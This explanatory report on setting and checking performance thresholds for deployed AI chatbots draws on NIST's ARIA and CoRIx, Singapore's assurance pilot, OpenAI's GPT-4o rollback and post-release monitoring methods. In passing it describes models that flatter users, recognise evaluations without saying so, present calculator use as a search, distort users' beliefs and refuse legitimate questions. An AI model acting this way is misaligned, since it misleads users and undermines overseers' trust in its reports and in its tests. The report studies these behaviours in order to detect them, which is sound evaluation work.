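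NIST (2025) calls the rules *guardrails*. A system violates a guardrail if it gives out prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so the TV system couldn't pass by refusing to discuss television. The benefits agency needs a rule that likewise covers both kinds of violation.

Field testers chose their own series, diets and journeys, so their questions were more natural than those of participants in the British medical trial, who acted out a script. The drawback is that NIST could not prepare correct answers in advance, the way the doctors in that trial did, because testers made up their questions on the spot.

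The agency could use both designs. Half of its volunteers would get a scenario with a known answer, such as "your housing benefit has stopped and you think the council has your income wrong". The scenario should use everyday terms and leave the volunteers to work out what to ask, because a term like "mandatory reconsideration" would give them vocabulary that real claimants lack. The other half would bring their own questions, and a caseworker would correct any bad advice before they left. Both groups should include people who rarely use websites or who write in a second language.

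### Judging the conversations

Seven annotators made 1,582 assessments of 508 dialogues for NIST. Most (964) concerned risk, and the others covered matters such as usefulness, style and how the conversation ended. According to the training material in NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, annotators learn about the whole programme, apply a common scheme, receive feedback to calibrate their judgements, and have their work checked.

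The most important question was whether the system had violated a guardrail. Before calibration, annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, or in 15% of the assessments that reached this question. The other 223 assessments did not reach it because the annotator had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the question before. The violation rate is 25% if undecided cases count as acceptable and 40% if they count as violations. An agency with a threshold between those figures would have to decide in advance how to treat undecided cases, or it could choose the result it wanted afterwards.

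The calibrated answers were 49 yes and 218 no, with none undecided, for a violation rate of 18%. Calibration may not explain the whole drop, because there are far fewer calibrated answers and they may come from a different mix of dialogues.

None of these totals shows how often two annotators disagreed about the same dialogue. If one annotator finds violations in 20 of 100 dialogues and another finds them in 20 different ones, both report a rate of 20% without agreeing on a single violation. The agency should have two caseworkers mark the same conversations independently and publish how often they agree. If they often disagree about what counts as a serious error, the agency has to define the term more clearly before setting a limit on such errors.

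NIST also questioned the people who had used the systems. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales such as "inaccurate" to "accurate", and rated how likely they were to prepare the meal or take the trip. That likelihood is only an intention, whereas the assisted outcome would be a meal that the tester cooked and could safely eat. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks took, and whether it was obvious when one succeeded.

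Field testers and annotators sometimes rated the same system differently. On NIST's scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, testers gave the TV system 0 for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations in its field tests. Part of the gap may exist because testers were asked only about spoilers, while annotators also counted permitted information that the system withheld. Testers rated the system at the midpoint of the scale for helpfulness and completeness, which would fit a system that withheld too much.

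### How CoRIx combines the scores

NIST combines all this evidence in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind it, called a *measurement tree*. The data sit at the bottom, and each point above them summarises the points directly below it, using a rule the evaluator chooses. Suppose one pair of results is 1 and 3, and another is 2 and 2. If the rule is the mean, each pair scores 2 and so does the whole tree. If the rule is the maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the whole tree scores 3.

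CoRIx converts each answer and label to the scale from 0 to 10. It combines these into a score for each question, then combines the question scores into one score for annotators and one for users. The score for red teaming or field testing is the mean of those two. Model testing has only annotators' scores because it involved no users. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores. NIST published three of these scoring trees, which drew on 196 sessions.

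| | Travel planner | TV system | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **CoRIx score (maximum)** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
| Mean of the three tests, for comparison | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

ARIA sets no acceptance threshold, so none of these systems passed or failed. If NIST had required a score below 5, the meal planner would have passed if judged by its mean score but failed if judged by its maximum. NIST also warns against comparing the columns, since each describes a different system and task.

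Taking the maximum is the more cautious rule, because a good result in one test can't cancel a bad result in another. But when samples are small, the highest of several uncertain scores is often high partly by luck, and the meal planner's 6.30 rests on the least evidence of the three, a script of eight prompts. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that small samples produced the high scores there. They offer three possible explanations for why model testing looked so much worse than field testing: users missed faults that annotators saw, the system handled automated single prompts badly, or the prompts were unlike real requests for meal plans. One prompt asks why the ingredients don't include cheese, which makes little sense unless the system remembers the earlier conversation. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, but annotators could mark field-test conversations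 alongside the scripted ones and look for faults that users had missed.

Taking the maximum also protects less than it seems to, because CoRIx first averages nearly all the scores below the top level, which can hide a serious fault. In model testing, the travel planner scored 3.00 for guardrail violations but at or near zero on the other four questions, so its model-testing score was only 0.72.

Even the choice between a median and a mean can change a system's score. NIST used the median of the field testers' question scores, which was 5.00 for the TV system. If it had used the mean, 3.33, the system's field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to about 3.46, and its overall score would have fallen to 3.55, the same as its red-teaming score.

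The agency's separate minimums for critical metrics should therefore apply to each test, and to each critical question within it, not to the combined score. The tree is still useful because anyone can trace the overall score back to the conversations that produced it. It also offers a strict way to compare versions of the same system. Greenberg and colleagues count one tree as lower-risk than another only if no score in it is higher. If a new version of the chatbot does better with red teamers but worse with field testers, neither version counts as lower-risk, and the agency has to decide which difference matters more.

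NIST wanted to measure validity, but it matched its questions to that concept only after testing. In future, it plans to match the questions as it writes them, and to show how uncertain the scores are. A threshold needs both, as it does in a randomised trial.

### NIST's later guidance

NIST has since turned from running tests to helping others plan them. In September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A month earlier, it had released a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is meant for any kind of AI, including systems that don't generate anything.

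The process results in a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. The draft illustrates this with a constructed example. In the benefits agency's case, a field test might be an event, a questionnaire a tool, and one block might hold the data on whether claimants understood the advice.

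Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The agency would go through them roughly as follows:

1. *Articulate and organize.* It states its objective, which is that more claimants should appeal in time, and plans the evaluation around it.
2. *Define and construct.* It decides what to measure and designs the tests.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs them.
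4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* It asks what the results show about the objective, and what they leave open.

Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests. He cites the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. A company that tunes its chatbot to pass a particular test may raise the score without improving the service. Marks would ask what an evaluation proved and left out, rather than whether the system passed.

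The agency has to decide whether to release the chatbot, and it can't do that without some idea of what would be good enough. Without a threshold, managers could read any results as encouraging. The agency can limit the damage from Goodhart's law by writing new scenarios for the final test and keeping them from the engineers. A flexible framework also lets an organisation design easy tests for itself, and outside testers are one safeguard against that.

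### Singapore's tests of real products

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot required outside testing. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it owns, launched the pilot in February 2025. It brought together 17 organisations that had AI systems and 16 specialist testing firms, which had to test the whole system and not just the model inside it. Nine of the systems were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and only one was still in testing, so most of the pilot's lessons about testing before release come from products already released. Twelve of the 17 systems served an organisation's own staff, and 12 kept a person in the loop.

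Each organisation began by naming the risks that mattered most to it, in one of two ways. Some rated each risk on a long published list of AI risks for their own system, as PwC and the bank Standard Chartered did for a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. Others started from what the organisation and the people affected cared about, and looked at regulations later. AIDX did this with Fourtitude, whose customer-service chatbot had to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities in Malaysia. Starting from a list makes it easier to satisfy a regulator. The second approach is quicker, according to the foundation, but may need justifying afterwards. I expect it would suit the benefits agency better, because a general list of AI risks is unlikely to include appeal deadlines.

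The testers then looked for something they could count.

| System | Tester | Risk | What the tester measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of job candidates (MIND Interview) | Fairly AI | Unfair bias | Differences in outcomes by sex, race, and the two combined |
| Emails to clients (Standard Chartered) | PwC | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Invented or contradictory statements, and how similar drafts from the same input were |
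| Anti-money-laundering assistant (Tookitaki) | Resaro | Inaccuracy | Whether names, dates and amounts were present and correct |
| Visitors' chatbot (Changi Airport) | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |

Ready-made metrics were often ambiguous. A "faithfulness" score might count statements that the source supports, or statements that the source doesn't contradict. An answer that adds an invented but plausible detail would pass only under the second definition. Standard scores for summaries can also give every fact equal weight, although a summary of a colonoscopy report may be useless if it gets the number of polyps wrong, however good the rest is. The foundation advises having a subject expert approve each metric and how the tester applies it.

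A system at Changi General Hospital extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up. The testing firm Softserve checked the system's intermediate steps as well as its output. It compared the extracted facts with an expert's, then ran the system's facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what the guideline would recommend. These checks show whether a bad recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied guideline. The benefits agency could likewise check separately whether its chatbot found the right rule and whether it applied the rule correctly.

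Finding suitable test questions was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. The testers used historical records, standard test sets, red teaming and, most often, simulation. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI worked with the airport to invent types of traveller, then used a language model to generate large numbers of questions they might ask. None of these methods had ordinary users try the system, so the pilot tested real products under largely artificial use. ARIA did use real people, but gave them artificial tasks. Good results with simulated travellers are weak evidence for release, as good results with simulated patients were in Bean and colleagues' trial.

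### Who sets the threshold in Singapore

The foundation and IMDA deliberately didn't ask for the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it means the pilot can't show how many systems met their owners' thresholds, or what the owners did about those that didn't.

The example thresholds in its report come from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI. One requires at least 95% of answers to a fixed test set to pass, and another allows one critical failure per 5,000 simulated runs, or 0.02%. The second isn't comparable with the 0.39% limit that follows from the charity's price for a missed deadline, because simulations deliberately contain more unusual cases than live use does. Mohiuddin also writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, but by the formula for independent trials it would take about 92,000.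 With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure is only 63%.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turned the lessons into voluntary guidance, after comments from more than 60 companies. Its three steps are to identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test for those risks, and assess the results. The kit covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to malicious prompts. It recommends public test sets for some of these risks, but not for bias or data leaks, because what counts as a fair decision or a secret depends on the organisation.

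IMDA rejects a universal threshold because a system for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for general customer enquiries. The kit offers guidance on setting reasonable thresholds but leaves the level to each organisation. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* similarly recommends that organisations set thresholds according to their own tolerance for risk. This is sensible, but, like EnterpriseVal, it leaves out the people who bear the risk.

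The tool that accompanies the guidance converts a final score into a grade from A to E, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. Grades are easy for managers to read, but they make results look more conclusive than they are, because the agency would still have to work out whether a B is good enough for advice about eviction.

Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. Several testers in the pilot had asked for common methods, because two firms testing the same system should get the same result. Organisations can use the same method to measure accuracy and still set different thresholds for it.

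### Cost and delay

Realistic testing is expensive because it needs people. ARIA's published trees drew on 19 field testers and 51 red teamers as well as the annotators, and Greenberg and colleagues list the upfront investment as a limitation of their method. The Singapore pilot was cheaper. Many of its tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, although a few took hundreds of hours.

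At £40 an hour, 100 hours would cost the benefits agency £4,000, which is what the housing charity thinks two missed deadlines cost. That seems reasonable for a service that answers thousands of questions a month. But the £4,000 covers only a test like Singapore's. A field test would add the cost of recruiting and paying volunteers, and a small charity with a chatbot for its own staff might reasonably decide that the extra evidence wasn't worth it.

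Delay is a more serious objection, because people can't benefit from a good system until it is released. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* is dated May 2024, and the pilot report appeared 18 months later, by which time developers may have replaced the models. But ARIA was a research programme that had to invent its methods. An agency that already has scenarios and a marking guide can reuse most of them for the next version.

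Whether delay does harm also depends on whether the chatbot is beneficial, which the test is meant to measure. Suppose claimants would ask the chatbot 10,000 questions a month. By the agency's figures, each question brings a net benefit of £1.80, so a month's delay costs £18,000. By the charity's figures, each question does £12.20 of harm, so the same delay prevents £122,000 of harm. The agency can't cite the cost of delay as a reason to skip testing unless it already knows that the chatbot is beneficial.

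### Small samples and narrow scenarios

Nineteen field testers are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if none had run into a problem, the true rate could still have been about 15%. Singapore's samples were larger but still modest, mostly a few hundred test cases, because participants spent much of their time deciding what to test.

A small field test can find common faults. If one user in five would run into a problem, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 19 volunteers will. The test can also reveal that users leave out their income or mistake a suggestion for a decision, which the agency's 500 written questions can't show. It can therefore give the agency good reason to delay a release, but it is weak evidence that release is safe. The agency should fix the problems the volunteers uncover, add the new kinds of question to its larger test, and use that test to measure the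 failure rate. It should measure the assisted outcome in a trial.

ARIA's scenarios are harder to defend because they use stand-ins for the real risks. NIST had good reasons not to ask volunteers to extract real private data or instructions for weapons. But a system that gives away the end of a television series might still protect medical records, because developers work harder on protecting those. Similarly, suggesting a recipe with nuts is poor evidence of racial bias, although both involve a failure to treat a user appropriately. NIST would need to show that systems that do badly on the stand-ins also do badly on the real risks. Until someone shows this, ARIA's scores are best read as evidence only about how systems handle the television, meal and travel scenarios.

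An organisation with one system and one purpose can avoid much of this difficulty. The agency doesn't need a stand-in for a missed deadline, because volunteers can ask about imaginary deadlines without risk. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) proposes planning field tests and red teaming around the setting in which people will use the system. For the agency, that would mean testing on a phone with a small screen, with a benefits letter in the volunteer's hand and perhaps an interruption halfway through.

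### When the model recognises a test

A realistic scenario also helps because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in live use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators can't rely on a model to tell them when it has noticed. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

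A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and a benefits chatbot has less opportunity to do so than an agent working alone for hours. But the agency can take precautions with little effort. It can send its test questions through the same web page that claimants will use, with the spelling mistakes and missing details of real enquiries, and mix them with volunteers' own questions. If the chatbot does clearly better on the tidy questions that the agency's staff wrote, the agency should base its decision on the results from the others, whether the model recognised a test or the tidy questions were simply easier.

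## How should performance be judged after release?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. The update started reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

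OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched the new version. Offline tests, which use stored questions and involve no users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI relied on the offline and A/B results and went ahead with the launch.

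Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it, so it had no threshold. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so the ratings that had probably encouraged the flattery also counted as evidence that the update was good.

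OpenAI changed its rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception, false statements or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. Previously it had used its tests of deception and false statements mostly to track progress. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers. The new rule doesn't specify how much concern among testers should block a launch. The benefits agency could set a more definite rule. For example, if two of its five testers object independently, it could pause the release until someone has written a test for the problem they raised.

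### Trying a new version on a few people

Before claimants see a new version of the chatbot, the agency can run it in the background on their questions. Evaluators see the outputs, but nobody acts on them. Jabbour and colleagues call this a shadowing study. The agency can then give the new version to a random 5% of claimants, and extend it to more in steps if no result crosses an intervention threshold. Utah has used a similar staged review for AI prescribing.

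If claimants ask 10,000 questions a month, releasing a version to 5% of them will produce about 500 questions in a month. That is as many as in the agency's original test, and too few to show that serious errors are rare. A small release is therefore more useful for limiting how many people a bad version harms than for proving that a version is good. It also misses harm that takes time to appear, since a claimant given the wrong deadline may not find out for a month.

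The other 95% of claimants provide a comparison over the same period, so a change in the benefit rules affects both groups. But detecting small differences takes a lot of marking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 1.5%, the agency would need about 7,700 marked answers from each version. A comparison also covers only what the agency chose to measure, as the GPT-4o case shows, so the agency should compare appeals made in time as well as ratings.

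### Audits and complaints

In a random audit, caseworkers might mark 200 conversations a week, chosen regardless of ratings or complaints. This gives a fair estimate of the failure rate, because claimants who never complain are as likely to be sampled as those who do. However, 200 a week is only 10,400 a year, so a failure that affects one conversation in 10,000 would turn up about once a year. The agency can sample more heavily from conversations about deadlines and weight the results to match live use. Auditors still can't see what happened after a conversation ended, so the agency should also phone some claimants, as Penda Health did with patients.

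Complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor measure of how common a failure is. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, collected at NIST workshops. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. According to research the paper cites, people also may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can. A rise in complaints might therefore only mean that an agency has made its complaint form easier to find. Public incident databases each use their own criteria, and another participant thought that news coverage heavily influences which incidents they include.

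Users sometimes even give good ratings to potentially harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

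Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what people did afterwards. They did find some users who regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The benefits agency has a simpler version of the problem. If its chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that she has no right to appeal, she may be grateful for a quick, clear answer, and she has no reason to complain.

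### Analysing usage without reading every conversation

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and users wouldn't want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. It works in five steps:

1. A language model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out personal details.
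2. Clio converts the topics into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups conversations with similar numbers.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without personal details.
4. Clio arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by, for instance, the share of requests that Claude refused.

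Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. On 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test did not measure whether Clio can recognise harm. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The method is useful because analysts don't have to know what they are looking for. Anthropic used Clio to watch for unexpected problems when it launched new features. Clio also found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which analysts could not have spotted from any single conversation.

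Clio's privacy rules make rare problems harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. If 20 claimants a month asked what to do after a partner had read their messages, a system with that minimum would delete the group before anyone saw it. Lowering the minimum would put privacy at greater risk, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from this kind of analysis even with its protections in place. Tamkin and colleagues also excluded Anthropic's business customers from their published results, so an agency that built its chatbot on Claude would need to do its own analysis.

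### Correcting an automated judge

The agency might also have a second language model, called an *automated judge*, grade every live answer. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* notes that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time, but agreement is misleading when errors are uncommon. A judge that passed all 500 of the agency's test answers would agree with the caseworkers 92% of the time while catching none of the errors.

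Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used program-generated conversations to study an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check that could block a release failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220, an automated judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of these notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the basket, and the judge filed nearly all of those under "brand voice" because the marking scheme had no suitable category. None of the notes affected the release check, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so a more perceptive judge wouldn't have helped.

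Even with that connection, a judge misses some wrong answers and flags some right ones. The agency can measure how often each error occurs by running the judge on answers that caseworkers have marked in audits.

| Caseworkers' verdict | Answers | Flagged by the judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 140 | 70% (hit rate) |
| Right | 400 | 20 | 5% (false-alarm rate) |

Suppose the judge then flags 1,020 of the month's 10,000 live answers, or 10.2%. Some of those are false alarms, and the judge has missed other answers that are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for a failure rate, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), it is

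true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the agency, this gives a corrected failure rate of (10.2% − 5%) ÷ (70% − 5%) = 8%. If its intervention threshold were 10% wrong answers, only the uncorrected figure would exceed it. The same judge would understate a high failure rate, flagging only 24.5% of answers if 30% were wrong. Its errors also make changes look smaller. If the true failure rate doubled from 8% to 16%, the share flagged would rise only from 10.2% to 15.4%.

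*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the result. At a true failure rate of 10%, the judge would flag 5% + (70% − 5%) × 10% = 11.5% of outputs, so the agency could compare the judge's raw figure with that.

The corrected 8% has a 95% interval of about 4% to 11% by Lee and colleagues' method, so the agency can't be sure the true rate is below 10%. Judging more live answers would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on only 400 right answers. With 1,600 right answers and the same error rates, the interval would run from about 6% to just under 10%.

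The correction works badly for rare errors. Suppose a judge that looks only for serious errors had the same hit and false-alarm rates. If 0.39% of answers had serious errors, which is the agency's limit, the judge would flag about 5.25% of answers, compared with 5% if none did. No affordable sample of human labels would measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell these apart. It would be better for caseworkers to check the flagged answers, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones. The correction also has no signal to work with if a judge flags nothing, as the release check did in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100.

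A correction is also valid only for the model whose answers the caseworkers marked. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the gap between a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate on biology questions. For the same judge, the gap was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing one model's correction for the other could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The caseworkers therefore need to mark a new sample whenever the agency changes its model.

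### Intervention thresholds and repeated checking

Participants in the NIST workshops asked for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, and one noted that it is often unclear what the plan is when monitoring finds something unusual. So the agency should decide in advance when it will act and what it will do. Its plan might look like this.

| Evidence | Intervention threshold | Action |
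|---|---|---|
| Weekly audits | Wrong answers above 10% | Return to the previous version |
| Checks of answers about deadlines | Serious errors above 0.39% | Staff answer all questions about deadlines |
| Complaints and follow-up calls | One eviction linked to the chatbot's advice | Suspend that type of question and investigate |

The last row needs no statistics, because one eviction is reason enough to investigate. For the others, the agency has to separate real deterioration from chance, and frequent checks make this harder. Suppose the chatbot's failure rate is exactly at the limit, and the agency tests a fresh sample every day with a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one.

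Watching several measures at once also makes false alarms more likely. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) simulates monitoring 12 signals from a healthy system, using alarm levels that had produced no false alarms on two earlier series of data. On new data, at least one signal raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time. The agency could divide its 5% false-alarm allowance among all the tests, but with ten measures checked daily for a month, each test would get less than 0.02% and would rarely detect anything.

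A *sequential test* avoids this for a single measure. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines it as a test whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often anyone checks the results. One kind keeps a running score that starts at 1. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the rule for updating it. If *p* is the highest acceptable failure rate and *r* is a worse rate that the evaluator wants to detect, each failure multiplies the score by *r* ÷ *p*, and each success multiplies it by (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

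If the agency accepts 10% wrong answers and wants to detect 20%, each wrong answer doubles the score and each right answer multiplies it by 8/9. An alarm goes off if the score reaches 20.

| Wrong answers among 40 audited | Score |
|---|---|
| 4 (10%) | 0.23 |
| 8 (20%) | 5.9 |
| 10 (25%) | 30 (alarm) |

When exactly 10% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. A score like this, which starts at 1 and can't go below zero, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The agency can therefore check the score after every audited answer and still keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the true error rate were 20% from the start, the alarm would go off after about 75 audited answers on average.

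This simple version is poor at detecting a rate of 12%, because the score still tends to fall. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* deals with this by averaging the scores for many possible values of *r*. The simple version also reacts slowly after a period of good performance. If 16 of the first 200 answers were wrong, the score would be about 0.00003, and a later rise to 20% would take more than 300 answers to detect. Another method, CUSUM, reacts faster because it stops the score from falling below a floor. However, it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing is wrong, so the agency has to choose how much time should usually pass between false alarms.

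Before release, the agency required evidence that the chatbot was good enough. After release, both monitors raise an alarm only when there is evidence that it has become too bad, so a chatbot slightly over the limit could run for months without setting one off. The agency should therefore also check at fixed intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether the chatbot would still pass the original acceptance threshold.

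### When earlier evidence expires

Some changes make old results unreliable before any alarm goes off. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that a threshold set for one model provides no certification for its replacement. Other changes can also make old results unreliable, including some that don't alter the model.

| Change | What the agency no longer knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
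| New model version | Accuracy, and how often the judge and caseworkers catch errors | Repeat the tests, mark a new sample for the judge, and start with a small release |
| New tool, such as submitting claims | Whether the chatbot can do harm that was previously impossible | Test the new actions with red teams before enabling them |
| New users, such as people sent from eviction letters | Whether they understand and act on the advice | Run a field test and measure their assisted outcomes |
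| Different mix of questions | Overall accuracy | Reweight the results, and test any new kinds of question |

Minor updates need testing too. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, but now concludes that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Its *Evaluation best practices* recommends running evaluations on every change. An agency that buys its model from a supplier should therefore ask for notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

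Evidence about a model can also go out of date while the model is still in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in what people asked may explain only part of the variation.

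### Turning live use into new tests

Real conversations can also supply tests for the next version of a model. WildBench, a 2024 test set, uses tasks from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, rather than tasks written by researchers. This makes the tasks more realistic, but a fixed set becomes outdated as people use newer models differently.

For each new model, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a fresh sample of recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and automated judges count the known kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same measurements to live conversations and compare the results with the pre-release forecast.

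In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested forecasts from simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the live rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to remove.

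The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. Overall, it did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. GPT-5.2 classified the replayed conversations as tests about as often as live ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% for traditional tests.

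The benefits agency should therefore keep two sets of test questions. The first would contain every failure that staff have confirmed, with several rewordings of each, and a new version of the chatbot would have to pass all of them. This set stops old faults from returning, but it contains only hard cases, so it can't show how often the chatbot will fail in live use. To estimate that, the agency needs a second set, drawn at random from recent conversations with identifying details removed, to replay with each new version.

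Replay still depends on the past resembling the future. It can't include questions from people who haven't used the chatbot yet, and it tests only the next reply, so it can't show what a claimant would have done after reading it. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. At 10,000 questions a month, the agency would need 20 months to collect even 200,000, and by then the benefit rules would have changed at least once.

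## How did Utah decide when an AI may renew prescriptions unaided?

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system run by the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions for long-term conditions. At first, doctors check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the next phase they check renewals only afterwards, and in the last phase they check only a sample. The state therefore has to decide when the system has done well enough to work with less supervision.

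Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a limited time to see how a new service works. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms for Doctronic. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

### Which prescriptions the system may renew

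A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system looks her up in a national database of dispensed prescriptions, and refers her to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

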